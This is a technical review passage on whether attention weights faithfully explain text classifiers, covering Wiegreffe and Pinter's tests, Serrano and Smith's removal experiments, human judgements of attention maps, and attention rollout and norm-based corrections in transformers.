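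Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests, which they ran on the same data with almost the same BiLSTM. In the first, they checked whether the task needs attention at all by training a version with every attention weight fixed at 1/T. This lowered the F1 score from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. On two news datasets the score fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both datasets, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case.

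Training a second model with uniform attention weights is a sensible check on a dataset, but it provides little evidence about a particular trained model, because the uniform model learns its own encoder and output layer to suit equal weights. The original model may depend on its learned weights even if a different model does not need them.

In the second test, they trained eight models from different random starting values to see how much the attention maps vary from that alone. The maps varied surprisingly little for SST but a good deal for notes without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less impressive.

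### Models that learned to attend elsewhere

The third test deals with the objection that nobody had shown a working model with the alternative maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter took an ordinary classifier, b, and trained a second one, a, to copy its predictions while using different attention weights. Training minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a‖α_b),

summed over the reviews, where ŷ stands for a model's predicted probabilities. A larger λ rewards the second model more for moving its attention away from the first model's. These are some of the results on the test reviews, with TVD and JSD averaged over all of them:

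| Dataset | λ | F1 | TVD from original | JSD from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| SST | 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| IMDB | 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

When λ was 0, training did not push the second model away from the original weights, and it ended up with similar ones. Together with the test of random starting values, this suggests that ordinary training on these reviews tends towards a particular pattern of attention rather than an arbitrary one.

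The attention weights are easy to change, however. On SST, the second model could attend to largely different words while the average TVD rose only from 0.032 to 0.038 and the F1 score hardly changed. On IMDB, the TVD doubled between λ = 0 and λ = 0.001 but was still only 0.022. Even with almost no overlap between the two sets of weights, the IMDB model had an F1 score of 0.888, compared with 0.879 for the model with uniform weights.

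Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the extent of the effect Jain and Wallace found "a considerable exaggeration". They give the example of an IMDB text, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". Jain and Wallace's method, which searches for an alternative map for each text separately, moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained alternative gave several words more than 0.1 each. The original model and both alternatives predicted "positive" with a probability above 0.998.

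How much this difference matters is debatable. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, stress that alternative weights are not necessarily as common as others had claimed. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes the same experiment as a sign that attention is not always faithful. Jain and Wiegreffe present both readings in their 2023 talk. They say that a steep rise in TVD as the maps diverge would support using attention as a faithful explanation, but that one could also object that predictions change little throughout and that attention varies a lot between random starting values.

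The trained alternatives answer the objection about free weights, since a real network computes them for every review. But the result is harder to interpret, because training changed the encoder and the output layer along with the attention layer. The second model may therefore reach the same predictions by a different internal route, and each map could be faithful to its own model. Anyone who concludes that the original map is unfaithful has to assume that models with the same predictions compute them in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse. Jain and Wallace's search doesn't need that assumption because it changes only the attention weights, but no model computed the weights it found.

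### Borrowed weights

For their fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether attention weights would help a simpler model. They replaced the BiLSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, and made it combine the words using weights supplied from outside the network, in both training and testing. They argued that if the alternative weights explained the prediction as well as the original ones, they should be just as useful to this network.

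| Weights that the simpler model used | F1 on SST | F1 on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the trained alternative (λ = 0.001) | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. On IMDB, it matched the BiLSTM's score of 0.902. With the alternative weights, it did much worse than with equal weights. For diabetes, it did better with the alternative weights than with equal weights (an F1 score of 0.503 against 0.404), but far worse than with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights (0.753). For distinguishing two types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked as well as the ordinary BiLSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to an unbalanced dataset and partly to the alternative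 weights staying closer to the originals than on the other tasks.

They concluded that the BiLSTM's attention had learned something meaningful about words and labels. The large gap in the last two rows supports this. The gain over the simpler model's own weights is weaker evidence, particularly on SST, where it is 0.007 on a test set of 1,725 sentences. That gain may also arise because the BiLSTM computes its weights after processing the entire review, so the weights can reflect its prediction. If it gives "good" a low weight whenever the review is negative, as in Yang and colleagues' plot for HAN, a model that can't use context will predict better with that weight.

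The weights' usefulness to another model shows that they contain information about sentiment, much as a successful probe would. They may still not explain the BiLSTM faithfully, because its own output may not have depended on the words with the highest weights.

The IMDB model that produced the alternative weights had an F1 score of 0.905, but the same weights gave the word-by-word model only 0.700. The IMDB model's hidden states must therefore have contained information that the heavily weighted words lack by themselves, presumably from the rest of the review. Someone who read its attention map as a list of important words would be misled, and couldn't tell this from the model's predictions, which are almost the same as the original's. Most BiLSTMs trained in the ordinary way are probably not like this, but neither a good F1 score nor a sensible-looking prediction is enough to tell which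 kind of model a map comes from.

Jain and Wallace's result is therefore narrower than their title, *Attention is not Explanation*, suggests. They showed that different attention weights often give a BiLSTM the same output, so a map alone can't support the claim that the model chose its label because of where the attention fell. They did not show that the learned weights are meaningless or that they are an inaccurate record of the sum the network computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights follow a regular pattern and contain useful information about words, which is enough to reject the idea that any other map would do as well. This doesn't establish that the maps are faithful, and their own trained alternatives are a reason to doubt it. They write that these should "provide pause" to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation in attention weights.

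### Later tests

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* whether attention picks out the hidden states most informative about the output. They measured this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They took the hidden state with the highest attention weight from each test review and estimated the mutual information between these states and the model's outputs across the test set. They did the same for the states with the second-highest weight, and so on down the ranking. They then compared the order of the weights with the order of the mutual information, using a version of Kendall's tau that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily to reduce the effect of noise from unimportant words.

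For a BiLSTM with additive attention, the average τ was 0.92. Across all the encoders and datasets tested, the average was 0.80 for additive attention but only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, the type used in transformers. Agreement was poor when the weights were nearly equal, so small differences in shading are not very reliable.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with trained alternative models. These diverged from the originals by an average JSD of 0.316 on SST and 0.482 on IMDB, but τ fell by only 0.04 and 0.08. In the alternative models too, the hidden states with the highest weights were the most informative. This fits the idea that two different maps can each accurately describe their own model.

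Wen and colleagues' result is still limited evidence that the attention map of a single review explains its prediction. They pooled hidden states from the whole test set, so τ could be high even if many individual maps rank the positions wrongly. Mutual information is also a form of correlation, and a hidden state can be informative about the output without affecting it. They acknowledge that their analysis connects the output to the hidden states and not to the words.

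Other tests suggest that attention may explain sentiment classification less well than some other tasks. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study of many language tasks. Attention weights agreed with other importance measures and with human judgement in tasks with two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but they did not give faithful explanations in tasks with a single text, which include ordinary sentiment classification. Jain and Wallace's correlations show no such clear divide. Their τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4 for pairs of sentences, much the same as for SST.

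By 2023 the two sides largely agreed. Jain and Wiegreffe both accept that attention in an LSTM can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that whether it is depends on the dataset and the model. They name three conditions, which underlie Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests: the model should need attention to perform well, the attention weights should be hard to manipulate without changing the model's predictions, and the weights should still be useful when each word is read out of context. On those tests, the IMDB classifier meets the first and third conditions but has trouble with the second. The SST classifier barely meets the first and fails the second.

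Some researchers have changed the models instead. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) adds information about the task to the attention weights for several kinds of encoder. In a joint paper, Jain and Wiegreffe used attention to select part of the text, then classified that part. If the classifier receives only the selected words, the other words can influence the label only by affecting which words are selected.

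## What happens to the prediction when the most attended words are removed?

An ordinary attention classifier uses the hidden states at every position, including those with little attention weight. Removing the most heavily weighted positions and checking whether the label changes directly tests whether the prediction depends on them. Serrano and Smith ran this test, independently of Jain and Wallace's search for alternative maps, to see whether positions with more weight matter more to the output.

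### Removing one weight

Serrano and Smith run a trained classifier on a text and record the predicted label. They then set the attention weights of the chosen positions to zero and divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. With these weights they compute a new summary vector, rerun the output layer and compare the new label with the original. They do not rerun the encoder, so the hidden states stay the same. Without the division, the summary vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training, and the output might not reflect how the model normally behaves.

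For the four-word review "dull plot superb acting", with attention weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 and sentiment scores of −2, 0, 3 and 1, the procedure gives these results:

| Word removed | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| dull | 2.29 | 0.91 |
| plot | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| superb | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| acting | 1.0 | 0.73 |

Removing "superb" leaves weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which renormalize to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The logit is then 0.6 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = −1.0, and the label changes to "negative". Removing "dull", the second-darkest word on the map, increases the model's confidence in its original label.

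If z is the original logit and the removed word has weight α and sentiment score x, the logit changes by

α(z − x) / (1 − α).

A large weight therefore makes a large effect possible, but the effect also depends on how far the word's score is from the logit. "Acting" has a score of 1.0, the same as the logit, so removing it changes nothing, even though it contributed 0.1 to the original sum. "Plot" contributed nothing, yet removing it raises the logit slightly because the other words take over its weight. The test measures how the logit changes when the remaining words share the removed word's weight, which is not quite the same as what that word contributed.

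Serrano and Smith applied the procedure to 24 models, training six designs on each of four datasets. Three datasets contain reviews, with Amazon and Yelp rated on a five-point scale and IMDB on a ten-point scale. The IMDB reviews average 395 words and are not from the two-class dataset that Jain and Wallace used. The fourth dataset, Yahoo Answers, sorts questions into ten topics.

Three of the designs are versions of HAN, the two-level network of Yang and colleagues. Serrano and Smith removed weights only from the final attention layer of these designs, which assigns weights to sentences. The other three designs have a single attention layer, which assigns weights to words. Each type has one version with a recurrent encoder that processes the whole sequence in both directions, one with a convolutional encoder that combines each item with its two nearest neighbours on either side, and one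 with no encoder.

The HAN with a recurrent encoder gave the correct label for 50.3% of the IMDB reviews and 63.0% of the Yelp reviews. The many wrong labels don't spoil the test, because an explanation can be faithful to a mistake. For each text, Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the most weight and, separately, another sentence chosen at random:

| Dataset | Only the top sentence changed the label | Only the random sentence did | Both did | Neither did |
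|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yahoo | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |

Adding the "only the top" and "both" columns shows that removing the most attended sentence changed the label of 14.4% of IMDB reviews, 10.4% of Yelp reviews, 10.3% of Amazon reviews and 9.2% of Yahoo questions. Removing a random sentence changed it much less often, in 3.6% of IMDB reviews for example, so the weights carry some information about influence. But in at least 85% of texts, the label stayed the same without the sentence that the map marks as most important. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the texts have few sentences. An Amazon review has about four, and the top sentence of four must hold at least a quarter of the weight.

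They suggest that repetition is part of the reason. If three sentences of a review each praise the product, any one of them may be enough for the label. Removing one may then leave the label unchanged even if the classifier used it, so an unchanged label is weak evidence against an attention map.

Comparing the full output probabilities, rather than only the labels, gives similar results. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two items had nearly equal weights. But even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher, the two removals often had almost the same effect. In a model with two labels, the formula above allows this if the top item's score is close to the logit. It can also happen if the model is so confident that the probability hardly changes.

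### Removing words until the label changes

Because removing a single item often had no effect, Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another, starting with the most attended, until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label with few removals. The ideal benchmark would be the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label, but a 73-word Amazon review has more than 10²¹ possible sets to check, so they compared attention with three other orders. If another order regularly changes the label with fewer removals, the attention weights do not identify the items that the label depends on.

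One of these orders is random. Another ranks items by gradient, which is how fast the probability of the predicted label rises as each attention weight increases. (Jain and Wallace took gradients with respect to the word vectors instead.) The last ranks items by the product of this gradient and the attention weight. In the simple two-label classifier, the gradient of the logit with respect to a word's attention weight is the word's sentiment score, and the product is the word's contribution to the logit.

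Suppose the attention weights in the four-word review were 0.4 for "dull", 0.1 for "plot", 0.35 for "superb" and 0.15 for "acting", with the same sentiment scores as before. The logit is then 0.4 and the probability of "positive" is 0.60. If we remove words in order of attention, "dull" goes first and the probability rises to 0.88. Removing "superb" next lowers it only to 0.65. If we instead remove words in gradient order, "superb" goes first and the probability drops from 0.60 to 0.27.

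On the real datasets, removing words in order of attention often changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but the gradient order did much better. In all 16 models with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient order was faster outnumbered those on which the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of all test texts. The product order was often slightly better than the gradient order.

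Some of this gap arises because attention weights have no sign, whereas the gradient ranking puts items that support the predicted label first. An attention map might therefore correctly show which positions affect the output, in either direction, even if it fails as a list of reasons for the label. Serrano and Smith mention a related limit of their test, which counts only influence on the predicted label.

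They also don't treat the gradient order as the true order of importance. Removing only the first item in the gradient order changed fewer labels than removing the most attended item in 14 of the 24 models. An item can have a strong sentiment score but so little weight that removing it has no effect. The product order combines the score and the weight, and removing its first item changed more labels than removing the most attended item in all 24 models. The difference was largest for the convolutional model with weights on the words of Amazon reviews, where removing the most attended word changed 8.1% of labels and removing the word with the largest product changed 35.4%.

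Many labels changed only after a long series of removals, and for some models and removal orders, the median text kept its label until nearly every item was gone. Serrano and Smith conclude that many cases involve the heavily weighted items "not actually being the reason for the decision". This conclusion is slightly too strong for the labels that changed last. Once most of the weights are zero, a few positions that the model had almost ignored share the entire weight, and the output layer receives a summary vector of a kind that rarely occurs in training. A label change at that point may reflect this unusual input more than the original reasons for the prediction. The comparison between orders is safer evidence because this problem affects all of them.

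The procedure also leaves the encoder's output unchanged, so it removes positions rather than words. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* instead deletes the word from the text and reruns the whole model, using five kinds of encoder on five datasets, including SST and IMDB. Deleting the most attended word changed an average of 8.4% of predicted labels for additive attention and 5.4% for scaled dot-product attention. Deleting the word with the largest product of attention and gradient changed 11.7% and 8.2%. Under both forms of erasure, removing the most attended word seldom changes the label, and choosing the word by attention and gradient together changes it more often.

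### How the encoder spreads a word's information

Repetition in the text can't explain why attention does worse than gradients at finding the important positions. Serrano and Smith suspected that a recurrent encoder takes information from the few words that decide the label and spreads it across the hidden states of many others.

Suppose that in the four-word review this mixing changes the sentiment scores to 0.4 for "dull", 0.9 for "plot", 1.4 for "superb" and 0.9 for "acting", while the original attention weights stay at 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The logit is still 1.0, the probability is 0.73 and the attention map is unchanged. But removing the weight on "superb" now lowers the logit only to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65, so the review remains positive. The word "superb" may be the only reason for the label, but the other three hidden states now carry its effect too, so the weight on its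 position doesn't measure the word's full influence. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) also showed that a model can use a word that receives little attention.

The three kinds of encoder let Serrano and Smith check this idea, because they differ in how far they can carry information before the attention layer. The table gives the share of texts whose label changed when they removed the item with the most weight:

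| What the weights fall on, and encoder | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, recurrent | 14.6% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Words, convolutional | 17.5% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Words, none | 27.9% | 15.5% | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Sentences, recurrent | 14.4% | 10.4% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| Sentences, convolutional | 18.1% | 14.4% | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| Sentences, none | 41.4% | 26.4% | 39.6% | 20.7% |

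On all three review datasets, the most attended item mattered more often when the encoder used less of the surrounding text. The word-level models for Yahoo showed the opposite trend. Serrano and Smith point out that words like "basketball" clearly indicate a topic, whereas "like" or "love" hardly separates a rating of 8 from a rating of 9, so a topic classifier without an encoder may be more confident in its labels.

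Models without an encoder change their labels more easily in general, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of mixing. In the sentence-level models for Amazon, removing a random sentence changed 5.4% of labels with a recurrent encoder and 19.8% without one. In both cases, removing the most attended sentence changed about twice as many labels as removing a random one, so attention was no better at identifying influential sentences without the encoder.

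Repeated removal gives stronger evidence. In the word-level models, labels changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention order was no longer at a disadvantage and generally did as well as the gradient order or better. Attention weights have no sign in those models either, so the missing sign can't fully explain attention's poor results elsewhere. The product order still often changed labels sooner, so even when attention weights apply to separate words, they are not the best available ranking.

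In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the mixing more directly, using conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state of a text and the mean of all its hidden states. A conicity of 1 means the hidden states all point in the same direction. The hidden states of an LSTM had a conicity of 0.68 on SST and 0.69 on IMDB, compared with 0.25 and 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. If the hidden states are alike, any weighted sum of them is much the same, so shuffling the weights may hardly change the output.

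Conicity alone doesn't determine how much the output will change. An average cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of roughly 46 degrees, so the vectors can still differ considerably, and only the differences that the output layer is sensitive to affect the prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest high conicity as one possible reason for unfaithful attention, and the measure supports little more than that.

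Mohankumar and colleagues also found that punctuation received 28.6% of the attention weight in Yelp reviews and 34.0% in Amazon reviews, although only about 11% of the tokens in each are punctuation marks. They suggest that the hidden state at a full stop summarises the sentence the encoder has just read. That would explain the weight better than the importance of the full stop itself, but a reader of the attention map can't see the summary.

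### Original and shuffled maps before human readers

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) sampled 100 IMDB cases with the model's own attention weights and 100 in which they had shuffled the weights among the words before computing the prediction. Annotators saw all 200 in mixed order and judged whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the prediction. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84.

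The same study also covered bAbI, a set of simple questions about short passages. The model has to find the sentence that answers the question, and its attention weights depend on both the question and the passage.

| Task and weights | Top words judged relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 22% | 24% |

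Shuffling the attention weights made most of the IMDB maps meaningless to the annotators but lowered the model's accuracy by only 7 points. In 74.5% of the shuffled cases, the prediction was correct even though the annotators saw no relevance in the top words. On bAbI, shuffling badly degraded both the maps and the predictions. With 100 cases per group, a 7-point difference could be partly chance. But Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights on the full test sets, and accuracy fell by only 5.1 points on IMDB and 1.7 on SST.

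The annotators' judgements measure plausibility, and the 84% for the original maps confirms that people find ordinary attention maps of reviews convincing. But this is poor evidence of faithfulness, because the results for the shuffled maps show that the model could usually reach the correct label without the weights that made its maps convincing.

One review in the study read "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The words "great", "too" and "bad" received the most attention weight. Vashishth and colleagues cite such cases to argue that attention over a single text works like a gate, letting through words relevant to either positive or negative sentiment and holding back the rest. They claim that these weights "cannot be interpreted as attention" and so do not reflect the model's reasoning.

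The first part fits Sun and Lu's finding that training raises the attention scores of positive and negative words alike, but the second part doesn't follow from the first. A gate that held back the only negative word in a review would affect the label. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular set of weights has such an effect, and in these IMDB models the effect was usually small.

### Tying hidden states to their words

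If mixing is the problem, a possible remedy is to train the encoder to keep each hidden state close to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder tried this with a BiLSTM. Their method, which they call tying, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

(δ / T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here e_t is the vector of word t before the encoder, h_t is its hidden state, T is the number of tokens and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The hidden state can still include context, but the penalty grows with the distance between h_t and e_t.

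They then checked how much the model depended on its weights by replacing them after training, either with equal weights or with a random shuffle. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for additive attention:

| Dataset and model | Learned weights | Loss with equal weights | Loss with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, ordinary | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| SST, tying | 83.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
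| IMDB, tying | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |

On SST, tying lowered the F1 score by 0.7 points and increased the drop caused by shuffling from 5.0 points to 18.0. A simpler change, attaching the word's vector to its hidden state, left the drop almost unchanged at 4.7 points, probably because the output layer can still use the original, mixed hidden state. Training the encoder to predict masked words from their context as a second task worked nearly as well as tying on SST, with a drop of 15.6 points.

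Tutek and Šnajder also looked at what the output layer would predict from each hidden state alone, as if it had all the attention weight. In one SST sentence they plot, most words in the ordinary model, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the complete sentence. After tying, the neutral words' probabilities moved towards 0.5. Averaged over the SST data, the single-word probability fell from 0.712 to 0.586. The ordinary model shows the same pattern as the mixed version of "dull plot superb acting", where every position contains some of the verdict, so it matters little which one gets the weight.

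Greater sensitivity to the weights is necessary for a map to explain why the model chose its label, but it is not enough. Giving the IMDB model with tying equal weights lowered its F1 score by 56.2 points to about 31, below what random guessing would achieve on balanced labels. The model had most likely begun to give nearly every review the same label. The drop shows that the model depends heavily on the weights, but not that the most attended words in a given review decided its label. Tutek and Šnajder do not claim that their modification is sufficient, and warn that even one bad explanation could have consequences where people rely on it for decisions.

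Mohankumar and colleagues addressed the same problem by penalising conicity during training, which pushes the hidden states of a text apart without tying each one to its word. On SST, conicity fell from 0.68 to 0.20. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%, matching a model that processes each word separately, so the more transparent model lost any accuracy the LSTM had gained from context. On Yelp, it kept most of the gain from context, scoring 95.4% compared with 95.6% for the ordinary LSTM and 92.9% for the word-by-word model. People preferred its attention maps to the ordinary ones for 72.3% of Yelp samples, though this again concerns plausibility.

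*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations* multiplies each weighted hidden state by a learned score that depends on the word but not on its context. With scaled dot-product attention, deleting the word with the largest product of attention and gradient changed 8.2% of predicted labels without this score and 11.3% to 12.6% with it, depending on the version. Deleting the most attended word changed 5.4% of labels without the score and 4.3% to 4.8% with it. The score thus improved explanations that combine attention with gradients, but not the plain attention map.

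All of these results depend on how much mixing the encoder does, and Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary tests with deeper networks suggest that extra layers increase it. With three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary model's score by only 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 on IMDB. With tying, the score fell by 13.9 and 21.3 points, so tying still had an effect, but on IMDB it was only about half as large as with a single layer.

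## Do attention maps explain sentiment predictions in transformers?

In Tutek and Šnajder's ordinary models, three LSTM layers were enough to leave the attention weights with little effect on the output. Transformers usually have more layers than that, and every layer mixes information between positions. The base version of BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head computes a row of weights for every position. The software adds a classification token at the start of a sentence and a separator at the end, so a sentence of 19 tokens takes up 21 positions. For that sentence, BERT-base produces 144 maps of 21 rows and 21 columns, or 63,504 weights.

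The output layer uses only the final hidden state of the classification token, as Mihaila (2026) explains in *Learning to Explain*, so that position has to collect whatever the prediction needs. Let x_i be the vector at position i when it enters a layer. Leaving out some rescaling, the layer changes it in two steps:

x_i′ = x_i + Σ_m Σ_j α_ij^(m) f_m(x_j)

x_i″ = x_i′ + F(x_i′)

Here α_ij^(m) is the weight that position i gives to position j in head m, f_m is a learned transformation of the vector at j, and F is a small feed-forward network. The layer adds x_i and x_i′ back unchanged through residual connections. An attention map shows only the α's, leaving out the residual connections, the transformed vectors and the feed-forward network.

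A large weight on "superb" in layer 12 therefore applies to a vector that 11 earlier layers have already mixed with information from other tokens. A small weight is just as hard to interpret, because the classification token may have received the word's information in layer 3 and kept it through the residual connections, making further attention to "superb" in layer 12 unnecessary.

### Which map to show

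A simple choice of attention map is the classification token's row in the last layer, averaged over the 12 heads. Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama have no classification token. They process text from left to right and predict the next word, so researchers prompt them to label a review as positive or negative, then explain the predicted word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use the attention weights of the last layer, while *ICE* averages the weights over all layers and heads. Results for "attention" in two papers may therefore come from quite different maps.

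Averaging also counts every head equally, although some heads add much longer vectors to the sum than others. The alternative is to pick one head. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found heads in BERT whose weights match grammatical relations well, for example by linking a verb to its direct object. But a clear pattern doesn't make a head important to the prediction. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found that many heads repeat the same few patterns and that disabling certain heads improved the model's performance. Someone with 144 maps to choose from can also usually find one that shades the emotional words, but that map may look convincing while giving little evidence of why the model chose the label.

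### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to combine the layers. Their method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that one position takes from another, and follows those proportions down to the input. If W_l is the matrix of attention weights in layer l, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, then

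A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

The first line attributes half of each position's new vector to the residual connection. The second line multiplies the matrices of all L layers, which sums over every path from an input word to a final position. The map is the row of R for one position, usually the classification token.

For example, a two-layer transformer might process a text with two positions. In both layers, the first position's attention row is (0.4, 0.6) and the second's is (0, 1). Adding the residual share turns these rows into (0.7, 0.3) and (0, 1). After the first layer, the first position holds 0.7 of its own word and 0.3 of the second word. In the second layer, it keeps 0.7 of that mixture and adds 0.3 of the second position, which still holds only its own word. The first position's final share of the first word is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and its share of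 the second is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51.

Other ways of combining the same weights give different answers:

| Method | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's weights only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both layers, no residual connection | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Rollout, residual share 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Rollout, residual share 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The last row shows attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's second method. It treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes, for each word separately, the most that could flow from that word to the chosen position. The results need not sum to 1. In this example, flow ranks the first word higher and rollout ranks the second higher, though both use the same adjusted weights.

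The fourth row shows how much depends on the equal split. The true balance between the residual connection and the attention output varies with the lengths of the two vectors, so it isn't fixed at one half. Rollout also leaves out the transformations f_m and the feed-forward networks. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a study of these matrices, words such as "influence" and "information flow" refer to what the rollout matrix encodes, not to the exact changes in the hidden states.

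Abnar and Zuidema first tested their methods on a grammatical task, predicting whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They trained a six-layer transformer, replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They ranked the words by this effect and by attention, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow.

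The results were much less encouraging for sentiment than for predicting a verb's number. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on the two-class SST data (SST-2), the last-layer maps' correlations with input gradients on 100 sentences were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All three are so low that the choice of method hardly matters. The task may explain the difference, since a verb's number depends mainly on one noun while several words can convey an opinion, but the two experiments also used different models.

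Researchers still use rollout. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it from the classification token to explain sentiment predictions, alongside two methods that don't rely on attention.

### Large weights on short vectors

The first equation above shows another gap in the attention map. What position j adds to position i in one head is α_ij f(x_j), so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length, or norm, of the whole product:

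‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.6 and "superb" a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.2 and 1.5. Multiplying weight by length gives 0.12 for the separator and 0.30 for "superb", which reverses their order on the attention map.

Clark and colleagues found that many heads in BERT put much of their attention weight on separators and punctuation, often more than half. Kobayashi and colleagues later ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the transformed vectors at these positions were mostly short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for all other tokens.

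Clark and colleagues had suggested that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. Softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head's weights can't all be zero, but most of the weight can go to a position that contributes little. The short vectors support this explanation. They also make it less likely that a full stop in BERT draws attention because it holds a summary of the sentence, as Mohankumar and colleagues suggested for LSTMs.

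The correction favors rare words, because BERT gives them longer transformed vectors than common ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector is 0.75. In a review, this should raise the score of "superb", but also that of a character's unusual name. The norm also discards the vector's direction, which determines whether a word counts for or against a label. In the one-layer classifier, a map of α_t ‖h_t‖ would still shade "dull" as though it supported the label "positive".

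### The first token

Models that process text from left to right show a similar pattern, called an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes heads that put 20–50% of their weight on the first token, even when it only marks the start of the text. A head's weights must sum to one, so the first token, like BERT's separators, receives the weight that the head doesn't use elsewhere.

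The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself and so never receives information from the rest of the text (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), a few neurons help to distinguish it by giving its hidden state an unusually large norm in the early layers. The same neurons respond to a word that is repeated many times in a row, and such words receive about as much attention as the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the strength of the sink depends on the depth of the model and the length of its training texts, among other things.

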